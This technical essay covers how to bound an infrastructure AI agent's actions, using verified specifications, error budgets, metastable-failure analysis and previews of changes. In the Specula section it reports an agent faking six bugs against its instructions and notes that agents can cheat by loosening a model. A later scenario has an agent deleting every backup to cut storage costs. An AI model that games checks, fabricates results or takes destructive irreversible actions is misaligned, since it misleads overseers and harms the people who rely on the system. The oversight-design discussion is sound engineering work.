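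AI models do much better when they can compare their work with running code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write a TLA+ model of an existing program, infer invariants for it and run TLC. The system also records the program's behavior and requires the TLA+ model to allow it. An agent can cheat by making the model allow almost anything. In one such case, a repaired model let a late message erase an entry that the replicas had already agreed on, and TLC caught this because the model now broke an invariant. An agent must also reproduce each suspected bug in the real program. About half of the suspected bugs turned out to be errors in the model or its invariants, and the agents used them to correct both.

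Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including MongoDB, a widely used database, and SONiC, software that runs network switches. The researchers had reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68 of those. The median check took 3.69 hours and cost $57, whereas the researchers' earlier specifications had taken months. On five of the systems, Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs, while an ordinary coding agent using the same model found two, or three with the official TLA+ tools. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found ten, and the agent faked six more by forcing the program into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited.

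Cheng and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the models or invariants are complete, and 99.1% of the invariants are safety properties. The agents got many invariants wrong at first and had to revise them for 36 of the 48 systems. One invariant for SONiC was that the two gateways on a link are never both on standby. It took four revisions because TLC kept finding legitimate situations where both are on standby.

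Invariants inferred from a program also describe what its developers built, which may not be what its users need. Textbook Raft confirms an entry only after most copies have written it to disk. Specula's agents found from MongoDB's revision history that it can be set to confirm an entry once most copies hold it in memory, so they replaced the textbook invariant with a weaker one. That was correct, because the developers had chosen this behavior to make writes faster. But if the shop used that setting and the power failed everywhere at once, it could lose confirmed orders without breaking the inferred invariant. An owner who cannot accept that loss has to state the stronger requirement.

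## Service level objectives and error budgets as safety variables

Engineers can measure how often an online shop's pages load too slowly, and agree on a limit in advance, even if they can't specify exactly how fast the pages will load. Google built site reliability engineering around such measurements, which are the closest thing software has to a pressure gauge.

### Indicators, objectives and budgets

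Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its first book on the subject, defines the terms. A *service level indicator* is a measure of the service that users get, such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a page takes to arrive. A *service level objective* (SLO) is a target for that measure. For the kettle shop, it might be that 99.9% of requests succeed over any 30 days. The *error budget* is the amount of failure that the objective still permits, here 0.1% of requests. If the shop receives a million requests in 30 days, 1,000 of them may fail. If requests arrive at a steady rate and the site stops working altogether, the budget lasts

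$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \text{ minutes} \times 0.001 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

The indicator must be chosen carefully. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and an alert based on the average would miss large changes in those slow requests. Response-time objectives therefore usually use percentiles. *Engineering Error Budgets*, from GitLab's handbook, gives an example in which at least 95% of requests in a five-minute period must finish within 100 milliseconds, and 99.95% of such periods over 28 days must meet that standard.

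Google advises against a reliability target of 100%, because it is unrealistic and pursuing it would slow down new releases. A team may therefore use its error budget, and changes are likely to use up most of it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample document from Google, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Under the policy, a team whose service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all changes except top-priority repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its objective. If there is a disagreement about the budget calculation, the chief technology officer decides.

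Under a strict freeze, an outage that uses up the month's error budget in one day would stop releases for a whole month, because the failures count against the budget for 30 days (Google Cloud, 2018). Google Cloud accepts that this may be too much for some businesses, but says they should at least cut back releases drastically.

### How fast the budget is burning

A team also needs warning before the error budget runs out. The obvious alert, which fires whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes, is too sensitive, because ten minutes at that error rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that this alert could fire 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its objective.

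Google therefore recommends alerts based on the *burn rate*, which is how many times faster than the sustainable pace a service is spending its budget. If e is the share of requests that fail, and T is the length of the SLO's period, then

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{e}{1 - \text{SLO}}, \qquad \text{share of budget spent in time } t = \text{burn rate} \times \frac{t}{T}$$

At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 14.4, one hour uses 14.4 × 1/720 of it, which is 2%. Google suggests these starting points for a 99.9% objective:

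| Burn rate | Held for | Budget spent | Whole budget gone in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | 50 hours | Call an engineer now |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | 5 days | Call an engineer now |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | 30 days | Open a ticket |

The one-hour alert does not always take an hour to go off. It compares the average error rate over the past hour with 14.4 × 0.1%, or 1.44%. If the shop had no errors before and then fails completely, the average after t seconds is t/3,600, so the alert goes off when

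$$t = 0.0144 \times 3{,}600 \approx 52 \text{ seconds}$$

The engineers then have about 42 minutes before the budget runs out. If only 2% of requests fail, the same alert takes 43 minutes to go off, but the budget would last 36 hours at that rate. Google also requires the burn rate over the last five minutes to exceed the threshold, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

### Letting the budget decide what an agent may do

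The shop could apply the same numbers to its agent with a rule like this, whose thresholds are only illustrative:

```
when the agent proposes a change:
  burn rate above 14.4 (1 hour and 5 minutes):  block, unless it reverses a recent change
  less than 25% of the budget left:             ask a person
  otherwise:                                    continue to the other checks
```

The exception matters because repairing an outage usually requires a change too. Without the exception, the rule would stop the agent from undoing its own mistake.

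Google already uses the error budget in roughly this way. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google considers the budget's status, among other facts, when it assesses the risk of an agent's action. If an agent asks to act alone and the risk looks high, the system sends the request to a person for approval. Bilal and colleagues propose a stricter condition, that the budget remaining after the action must stay above a minimum. They present this as an example rather than a description of existing systems. Checking the condition requires forecasting the action's effects, which is much harder than reading the current budget.

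The shop might also want a separate budget for its agent. If people and the agent share one, the budget can hide the agent's failures in a month when people cause few, or the agent can use up the allowance people need for their releases. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups* describes a partial precedent, in which labels on each request are used to assign its failures to the team responsible for that feature. But a label identifies the feature that failed, and the shop would need to know which change caused the failure. If the agent reduces the database's memory on Monday and an engineer's new search page overloads it on Thursday, both changes contributed to the failures.

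*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, avoids this difficulty by counting decisions instead of requests. With an objective of 99% and 500 decisions a month, an agent may make five bad ones, including breaches of policy and actions outside its remit. The agent gains autonomy while the budget is healthy, needs more human review as the budget runs down, and gains no further autonomy once the budget is spent. This is simple to administer, but a mislabelled log file and a deleted customer table each count as one bad decision. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) accounts for severity with a risk budget for each task, which covers the expected impact of a failure, whether anyone could reverse it, and the use of the error budget. Someone has to estimate these before the agent acts.

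None of these works reports whether gating an agent by its error budget reduced outages. Google measured a drop of about 44% in mitigation time for incidents where engineers had AI-built dashboards, but that result concerns diagnosis rather than gating.

Some evidence supports using an SLO to trigger an agent's work rather than restrict it. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested a repair system on four machines running Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers. When response times broke the objective, a planner, either fixed rules or a language model, chose from a short list of repairs, and separate code checked the choice. In all ten runs with a faulty release, the system chose to reverse it, while the standard tool for adding capacity either made more copies of the faulty program or did nothing. In another test, a program behind the front page caused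 delays that customers saw there, and both kinds of planner identified that program in every run. The experiment was small, and the researchers planted the faults themselves.

### The budget against the four tests

An error budget's main strength as a safety variable is that it is easy to measure. A program can count failed requests without understanding the shop or what caused the failures. Suppose the agent changes the database port from 5432 to 5433, a mistake that nobody thought to forbid. Orders fail, the burn rate jumps, and the alert goes off. The agent also can't avoid the alert by justifying its change, provided that it has no permission to edit the monitoring.

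The count is less useful when few requests arrive. If the shop receives ten an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of a 30-day budget by Google's calculation. The burn rate for that hour is 100, so the rule above would block the agent over one dropped connection. The shop is quiet at night, which is also when its owner would most like the agent to do maintenance. Google suggests adding artificial requests, but warns that their successes can hide failures that real users experience.

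The limits pass the second test in an unusual way, because people choose them. The 99.9% target is a judgement about what customers will tolerate and what the organization can afford. Everyone can agree on the target, and on what happens when the error budget runs out, before there is an outage. Once the budget is spent, an engineer who wants to ship a feature has to argue against a policy that managers have already signed, and so does the owner of an agent that is trying to make changes.

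The error budget's main weakness is that it gives little warning, because it counts failures that users have already experienced. This is good enough for slow faults, since stopping when 2% of the budget has been used prevents most of the permitted harm. Sudden faults leave much less time to respond. With an objective of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which Google notes is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems take readings. Google advises making a total outage very unlikely, for instance by releasing a change to 1% of users first.

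The standard fallback, halting changes, prevents further mistakes but does not repair the current one. Habibi and Leon-Garcia note that the same slow response time can call for different and sometimes conflicting repairs, because running more copies of a program helps if it is short of capacity but may make things worse if the machines are already overloaded. An SLO is a good alarm because it does not depend on the cause of a problem, but the agent still has to diagnose that cause.

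### A healthy budget and no backups

Some harms do not use up any of the error budget. If the agent publishes the database password by mistake, customers' requests keep succeeding, and the service level indicator would count an attacker's successful requests as good service too.

Suppose instead that the owner asks the agent to cut storage costs. The shop keeps 30 nightly backups, and nobody has opened one in a year. On the first of the month the agent deletes them all and switches off the nightly job. That day the shop receives about 33,000 requests and ten fail, as usual, so the burn rate stays at 0.3. The shop still has 70% of its budget, so the rule above allows the agent's next change. Under *The CASE Framework*'s scheme the agent might earn more freedom, unless somebody had noticed the deletion and recorded it as a bad decision.

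On the 20th, a faulty release corrupts the orders table, and the corruption spreads to the second copy of the database. The site goes down and the alert goes off within a minute, but there is no intact copy to restore. The engineers reopen the site after two hours with an empty table, having used 278% of the error budget. Thirty days later, those two hours drop out of the calculation and the reading returns to 70%, although the orders are still lost.

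Google reliability engineers Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets suited simple web services, but that data loss and privacy breaches need "error budgets of zero". The burn rate is undefined for a budget of zero, because its formula divides by the budget. It therefore can't warn operators before a loss or breach happens.

A more helpful indicator for the shop would have been whether a program could restore the latest backup each day. That test would have failed on the second of the month, more than two weeks before anybody needed the backup. But the program could also be faulty. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a system that runs AI agents, reports that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty commands for months without anyone noticing. The remedy was to cause violations on purpose and see whether the checks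 caught them.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss call a condition like the shop's a *hazard state*, one in which bad luck will lead to a loss. Google was in one for several weeks in 2021. A program there reduces the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. It received a wrong figure for an important service and calculated an allowance far below what the service was using. Google's system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone. Users noticed no problem during the delay because the service still had all its resources. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

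### Measuring trouble before users feel it

Engineers can get earlier warning from *leading indicators*, quantities that change before requests start to fail. The shop could monitor the number of requests waiting in a queue, its spare capacity, and its *replication lag*, which is how far the second copy of the database is behind the first. In terms of the operating envelope, the SLO helps define S, the states in which users are not suffering harm, while a leading indicator may help find the edge of E, the states from which the shop can still avoid that harm.

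Finding that edge takes work. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server needs an average of s seconds for each. The fraction of time the server is busy is ρ = λs, and the average response time is

$$R = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

If each request takes 20 milliseconds of work and the owner wants an average response within 200 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of ρ = 0.9, or 45 requests a second. A sale brings in 22.5 requests a second, far more than on an ordinary day. The average response then takes about 36 milliseconds, and the shop appears to be running at half its limit.

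Now the agent releases a version of the page that needs 40 milliseconds of work. The limit falls to 20 requests a second. The shop is now over the limit, with an average response of 400 milliseconds, although traffic has not increased. The limit on ρ also falls, from 0.9 to 0.8. An alarm set at 45 requests a second would not go off. Real services are more complicated than this model, so engineers usually find the limit by sending more and more traffic to a test copy until it misses the objective. They would have to repeat the test after any release that might change the result, and an agent may make several releases a day.

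How busy each server can safely be depends on how many servers share the traffic. If there are two and either may fail, neither should be more than half busy, because the remaining server has to carry all the traffic. With three servers, the limit is two-thirds. An agent that removes a third server that looks idle therefore lowers the safe limit for the other two while raising their load.

The business owner has to set the limit on replication lag by deciding how many lost orders are tolerable. If the database confirms orders without waiting for the second copy, a five-minute lag puts ten orders at risk when the shop takes two a minute, and a hundred on its busiest day.

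Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser write in a post on Google Cloud's website that a fixed threshold is hard to set for a cloud product whose customers use it in very different ways, so Google also uses AI to look for departures from normal behavior. This saves engineers from setting every limit by hand, but it measures how unusual a reading is rather than how dangerous it is. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that such a detector can mistake the launch of a new feature for a failure. The detector could also miss a slow loss of spare capacity if each day looks much like the day before.

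## Failures that occur while every component is within its limits

Queue length, spare capacity and replication lag each describe one part of a system. Even if engineers set a sensible limit for each, the whole system can still collapse, because each part's response to a brief disturbance can prolong it for the others.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named such collapses *metastable failures* and distinguished three states. A system is *stable* if its load is low enough for it to recover from temporary overloads on its own. It is *vulnerable* if it works normally but a temporary overload could make it collapse. In the *metastable failure* state, it stays overloaded and does almost no useful work. A trigger, such as a burst of visitors or a faulty release, pushes a vulnerable system into this state, and a feedback loop keeps it there even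 after the trigger is gone.

### The retry calculation

Suppose a delivery company runs a service that quotes prices to the kettle shop and many other shops. The service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers normally generate 700. A shop's program waits one second for an answer. If none comes, it sends the request again, up to three times, because faults are usually brief enough for a second attempt to work.

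One afternoon a backup job takes up so much processor time that the service can handle only 600 requests a second. The queue grows by 100 requests a second, so after six seconds it holds a full second's work. Requests that arrive after that get their answers too late, and the shops' programs start to resend them. The service cannot tell which programs have stopped waiting, so it works through the abandoned requests as well. The backup job ends after eight seconds:

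| Period | Requests the service can handle each second | Attempts arriving each second | Requests waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 seconds | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| 8th second | 600 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| 9th second | 1,000 | 2,100 | 2,600 |
| 10th second | 1,000 | 2,800 | 4,400 |

By the tenth second the service has its full capacity back. Customers still arrive at only 700 a second, but each now causes four attempts, so the queue keeps growing and every answer arrives after the program has stopped waiting for it. If the backup job had ended one second earlier, the queue would have cleared in less than three seconds.

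While every attempt is failing, each customer makes four attempts, so the queue shrinks only if fewer than 250 customers arrive each second, which keeps attempts below 1,000 a second. At 300 customers a second, the service would still receive 1,200 attempts a second and stay overloaded, although it handled 700 customers a second easily before the backup job. Once the queue is short enough for answers to arrive in time, the resending stops and demand can return to 700 customers a second.

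Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general version of this. A system cannot stay in a metastable failure if its normal demand is below

$$\frac{\text{normal capacity}}{w_L \times w_C} = \frac{1{,}000}{4 \times 1} = 250$$

where w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity.

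So the edge of the envelope is 250 requests a second, the rate below which the service recovers from any temporary shock without help. No component displays this number. At 700 requests a second, the service's gauges show it 70% busy with no errors. Its engineers know that it can handle 1,000 but may not know how many times the shops' programs retry, and the shops' engineers don't know the service's capacity. If an agent at each shop raised the number of retries from three to five to make checkout more reliable, the edge would fall to 167 without changing any gauge reading. If the shops kept three retries but their requests passed through a second layer of software that also retried three times, one customer could cause 16 attempts, and the edge would be about 62.

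Hardly anyone would run a service at a quarter of its capacity, though. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state because it is much more efficient. In their example, a database can handle 300 requests a second. The operator adds a cache that answers 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. In a 2021 blog post on Bronson's paper, Brooker wrote that such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research. He also compared the paper's observations about organisations with those of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes people's work toward the boundary of safe operation. An agent told to cut costs would be under the same pressure, and would see a service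 running at 25% of its capacity as wasteful.

Between 250 and 1,000 customers a second, the outcome depends on how far the loop has gone when the trigger ends. At 700 customers a second, the service can keep up if each customer causes, on average, fewer than 1,000/700, or about 1.43, attempts. In the table, each customer causes one attempt for the first seven seconds and two after that. An engineer could monitor attempts per customer if the programs labelled their repeat attempts, and this would be a much better gauge than processor load, but in this example it would have given only about a second's warning.

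### Metastable failures at real companies

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one at Twitter that they could study from the inside. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. The reports varied in detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausibly metastable.

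About 45% of the triggers were either unnoticed bugs or engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change. About 35% of the incidents involved a burst of load, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers reduced the load in more than half of the incidents, and many also restarted servers. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days.

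The Twitter failure involved a different loop. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in one of the company's core services and filled its memory. The service then spent more time on *garbage collection*, finding memory it no longer needed, which left less processor time for requests, so more of them piled up. Operators cut the load in three rounds. When the load was back to its level before the test, the share of successful requests was still falling. It stopped falling only after they cut the load further, and it stayed below the company's target until they restarted the service. Capacity shrank while demand stayed the same, so counting repeat attempts would not have given any warning.

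The researchers also induced the retry failure on purpose, in a MongoDB database running on three machines. Programs sent it about 6,200 successful requests a second and resent each failed request up to four times. The researchers then cut the main machine's processor time for a few seconds:

| Cut in processor time | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | normal | recovered |
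| 80% | 10 seconds | normal | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | normal | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 30% lower | recovered |

In the run that failed, the database received about 20,000 attempts a second and completed only 600, and it was still failing when the experiment ended several minutes later. An operator who had seen it survive a 78% cut would have had no reason to expect this from an 80% cut.

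Engineers who misunderstand the loop can also make it worse. In 2014, some of Amazon's storage servers overloaded a service that tracked which servers were active, and after several failed attempts they took themselves out of use. The engineers decided that the servers should keep retrying instead. About a year later, storage servers for another Amazon database kept retrying requests to a similar service, which helped cause another metastable failure. Spotify's engineers added detailed logging for failed requests to help them understand an outage in 2013. In a later outage, the logging made each retry use more resources. An agent that repairs systems could easily make changes like these, since each one is a sensible response to the previous incident.

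### Calculating the edge in advance

Bronson and colleagues called it an open problem to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen yet. Several groups have since tried to find the threshold for such failures before a system crosses it.

Engineers at AWS, working with academics, use a series of models to study metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple probabilistic model with two variables, the number of requests in the queue and the number of failed requests waiting to be retried. For each combination of the two, the model gives the most likely next step. A plot of these steps takes milliseconds to draw and shows where the system starts to drift toward a full queue. The researchers study promising cases further in a detailed simulation, then with a dummy service on real cloud machines, and finally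 in a load test of the real service.

In one simulation, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Programs wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. Demand rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server has still not recovered half an hour later, because a full queue takes 15 seconds to clear and the programs stop waiting before their answers arrive. If the queue can hold only 35, it clears in 3.5 seconds, the answers arrive in time, and the server recovers. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, the server is certain to recover only if demand is below 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second, since each request may be sent six times. The formula assumes the worst case, and limiting the queue can make a much higher demand safe.

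*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilistic model to predict how long recovery will take. In one example, a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5 gets stuck after a burst of load. By the formula, operators would have to cut demand to 2.5, since each request can cause four attempts, but the model predicted a quick recovery at 8, and a simulation confirmed it. The server probably recovers at 8 because the full queue takes about ten seconds to clear and the programs wait nine seconds, so fewer requests are lost than in the delivery company's case. Cutting demand more than necessary also does harm, because operators turn away customers they could have served.

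These models leave out much of a real service. Isaacs and colleagues found that retries made up a 20% larger share of requests on the dummy service than in the simulation, and had not yet explained why. They simulated at most three interdependent services. They also write that the models have little practical value to operators until a test of the actual system confirms the result.

Other researchers look for the loop itself. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, represent a system as queues with work flowing between them. They prove that a system can have a metastable state only if some quantity depends, directly or through others, on its own earlier value. Such a loop is not enough, since an ordinary queue has one and recovers normally. To test whether a particular state is metastable, they compare a copy of the model that starts in that state with one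 that starts empty, and check whether some sequence of inputs can make their outputs differ forever. Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *CSnake*, search for loops in real software by injecting faults and linking the effects of one fault to the causes of the next.

The loop can occur without an overload of requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming company, where a program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each server regularly sent the manager a signal, and if the signals stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke a replacement. After several servers crashed, the rest had too much work and failed to send their signals in time. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but the replacements took longer to wake up, so even fewer servers shared the work. The replacements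 were then overloaded too. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Replacing servers that don't respond is a normal job for an infrastructure agent, and nothing in the manager's instructions was wrong. The researchers redesigned the manager to delay each sleep command until the replacements were awake, and proved that the new version always returns to the minimum number of servers. The proof assumes that the crashes eventually stop, that the crashed servers come back, and that the designers know how long a server takes to wake up, but it doesn't require them to know why servers miss their signals.

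### Systems that disagree about what a message means

Two systems can also fail together without a loop or overload, when each follows its own rules and the rules don't match. Suppose the shop's warehouse program reports a stock level of -1 for a product that nobody has counted yet. The website adds up the stock from two warehouses, so if one has 40 kettles and the other hasn't counted its kettles, the website shows 39. Both programs work as their developers intended, and tests of either one alone would pass.

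In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) call these *cross-system interaction failures*. They collected 120 of them from seven open-source systems that companies often run together, such as Spark, which processes large amounts of data, and Hive, which organises data into tables. For each failure they looked for the mismatch between the two systems, because you can't understand such a failure by examining only one system. They grouped the mismatches by whether they involved the data that systems exchange, the commands systems use to coordinate their work, or configuration and monitoring.

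*Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024), a talk about this research, describes a case very close to the warehouse example. Spark requested the size of a compressed file, received -1, and failed because its code did not allow for a negative size. Xu and Sun attribute the problem partly to a lack of formal descriptions of how systems should interact. An engineer could prove an invariant for each system and still miss the error, because it lies in an assumption that neither specification contains.

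Mismatches of this kind are easier to find in advance than feedback loops, because engineers can test two systems against each other. Tang and colleagues passed data between Spark and Hive and found 15 discrepancies that nobody had reported. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten systems that all exchange data form 45 pairs, and upgrading any one of them means repeating nine tests.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

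In October 2025, a race condition started an outage by leaving Amazon's database service, DynamoDB, without an address. AWS restored the address at 2:25 a.m. on 20 October, but the outage continued into the afternoon because other systems had by then started to fail in ways that did not depend on the missing address.

The first was the system that manages the physical servers on which AWS runs customers' virtual machines. It holds a *lease* on each server, a temporary claim that it must renew by checking the server every few minutes, and it can start new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed while the address was missing, and the leases slowly ran out. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so many customers saw nothing wrong at this stage.

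When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As a hypothetical example, if the system can complete 100 renewals a minute and an attempt times out after ten minutes, it can work on 1,000 renewals at once and finish them just in time. If it works on 5,000 at once, each would need 50 minutes, so they all time out. Renewing the 5,000 in batches of 1,000 would complete them all in 50 minutes.

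The engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that managed the leases, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. This was a metastable failure in Bronson's sense. The missing address triggered it, and the loop of timed-out renewals kept it going for three hours after the address was restored.

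A second backlog then formed in the system that distributes network configurations to new virtual machines, so new machines went into service before their network connections worked. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, automatically remove any machine that fails a health check. The checks failed and then passed as the configurations arrived, so healthy machines kept dropping out of service and coming back. This extra activity slowed the health-checking system, which led to the automatic removal of still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. Virtual machine launches returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., about eleven and a half hours after the address was restored.

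The health checks provide the kind of safe fallback an envelope requires, since it is normally right to stop sending traffic to a machine that doesn't answer. Here the fallback reduced capacity because a delay elsewhere made healthy machines appear unhealthy. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. It is also building tests of lease renewal after an outage.

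### A gap in the models or a limit on modelling

The new tests support the view that such failures come from incomplete models, which engineers can improve. A calculation or a test could have shown how many leases the lease system could renew at once before they timed out. Isaacs and colleagues say they aim to rule out metastable failures in every service their company manages, and they already advise teams at AWS on which configurations to avoid. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare the problem with *deadlock*, in which programs wait for each other forever. Engineers can detect a deadlock by looking for a cycle in a diagram of which program is waiting for what, and the researchers hope for a similar test for metastable failures.

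Others think that models will always fall short. In *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025), an online discussion of Amazon's account, one commenter told readers to read Richard Cook's essay *How Complex Systems Fail* before the account itself. Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued that a complex system always contains many small flaws, which keep changing, and that disasters happen when several combine. Safety is then a property of the whole system, and nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts. Like Lorin Hochstein, Cook also warned that repairs can introduce new ways to fail. David Woods, an engineer who worked with Cook, argues that any system can cope with only a limited range of conditions and that the world will keep producing conditions outside it.

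Some of the research on prediction supports Cook and Woods. Farahbakhsh and colleagues retell a case in which an air conditioner broke down and a server overheated. A hardware-protection program put the server to sleep, but the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. This feedback loop runs through the temperature of the room, which designers of load balancers rarely include in their models. A proof that a model contains no loop does not cover variables outside the model. The researchers expect work on these failures to resemble security research, in which each new kind of attack exposes new weaknesses.

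Each of these failures, on its own, looks like a gap in a model. Engineers could have included the room's temperature, and they could have found 250 with a single division once they knew the capacity and the number of retries. But no calculation shows which variables are still missing, and better tools won't change that. Engineers can compute a limit worth enforcing for a known loop, as long as they recompute it when a retry setting or a queue size changes, but they have much less reason to believe that they have found all the loops.

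An infrastructure agent makes this harder because it can become part of a loop. Suppose the shop's agent restarts a web server whenever pages load slowly. During each restart the other server carries all the traffic and slows down, so the agent restarts it next. Engineers could find this loop with a model if the agent always followed that rule, but an agent that restarts a server in one case and adds capacity in another has no fixed rule to model. They could instead treat its actions as outside shocks, as the proof for the cluster manager treats crashes. That proof holds only if the shocks eventually stop, so something other than the agent would have to make it pause long enough for the system to settle.

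## Previewing the effects of a change before making it

Engineers may never find every loop in a system, but before each change they can estimate what that one command will do. A *preview* estimates F(x,u), the state that command u would produce from state x, without running u on the real system. Previews range from comparing descriptions of the system, which takes the fewest resources, to running real software or real traffic, which is the most realistic.

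### Terraform plans

The shop might apply its configuration files with Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp. Terraform keeps a record, called its *state*, of every real object it manages and that object's last known settings. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the objects' current settings, updates the record, compares it with the files, and lists the actions that would remove the differences, without carrying them out.

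Suppose the owner asks the agent to enlarge the database's disk from 50 to 100 gigabytes. Amazon can do that to an existing database, so the plan shows an update in place and nothing to destroy. The owner then asks for the disk to be encrypted as well, and the agent changes one more field from false to true. The plan, shortened, becomes:

```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
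      ~ allocated_storage = 50 -> 100
      ~ resource_id       = "db-K3M9" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one. The requested encryption requires this because Amazon can encrypt a database's disk only when it creates the database. The new database would be larger and encrypted but empty, and the plan does not show that the orders would be missing from it.

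A program can also read this list. HashiCorp sells a service that checks a plan against policies written as code before the plan is executed, and an agent without override permissions cannot skip a mandatory policy. A rule that no plan may destroy a database would catch this deletion, even though nobody typed a delete command.

Some values do not exist until Terraform makes the change, and the plan shows these as "known after apply". For example, if a network rule will admit a new server whose address the provider has not yet assigned, a policy that requires the address to be in 10.0.1.0/24 cannot be checked against the plan.

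Plans also omit objects outside Terraform's record. If an engineer created a reporting server by hand and it reads the database every night, replacing the database could break its reports, and the plan wouldn't list the server. Terraform detects manual changes to objects in its record, which HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* calls *drift*. But if the agent widened an address block by hand to end an outage, the next plan would propose narrowing it again, and anyone who approved the plan without knowing why the block was widened would bring the outage back.

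HashiCorp warns that changes made after Terraform produces a plan can make the final effect differ from what the plan showed. An engineer can save a plan and have Terraform execute exactly that plan later. Terraform refuses to run it if its own record has changed since the plan was made, much like the version guards that Zheng and colleagues tested. This check misses changes people make by hand, because they don't alter the record.

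Even an up-to-date preview can describe a change that fails, or one that succeeds but does the wrong thing. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a configuration that refers to an outdated machine image, the stored software from which a server starts. The configuration passes checks on its text, and the error appears only when the provider tries to create the server. The system in that paper therefore adds a real trial deployment and returns any errors to the model that wrote the configuration. But a trial deployment won't expose a misunderstanding of the request. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), 23.8% of the errors of intent found in Terraform written by language models involved outdated or deprecated resources that passed technical validation but did not do what the user needed.

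### Kubernetes dry runs

A *dry run* executes a command in a mode that reports what it would change without changing it. Kubernetes has a realistic version because its control plane processes the request. The control plane merges the request with the existing object, fills in missing values, and passes the result to *admission controllers*, programs that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. The Kubernetes documentation warns that some generated values, such as identifiers and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run.

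The dry run stops before the cluster acts on the change. According to the manual for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, no programs start and the control plane does not contact outside systems. The dry run can therefore succeed even when the shop's program would never start, for example because the agent misspelled its name or asked for more memory than any machine has.

An admission controller might also have side effects, such as writing to a billing system. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the control plane therefore processes a dry run only if every controller involved has declared that it causes no side effects during one. If a controller's developer declares this wrongly, the dry run will cause real side effects.

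In Kubernetes, a dry run requires the same permission as the real change, so the shop cannot use permissions to let its agent preview a change but not make it. A separate program could hold the permission and run previews for the agent. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google requires every system its agents use to support dry runs, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can all see the predicted outcome.

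### Emulating a network

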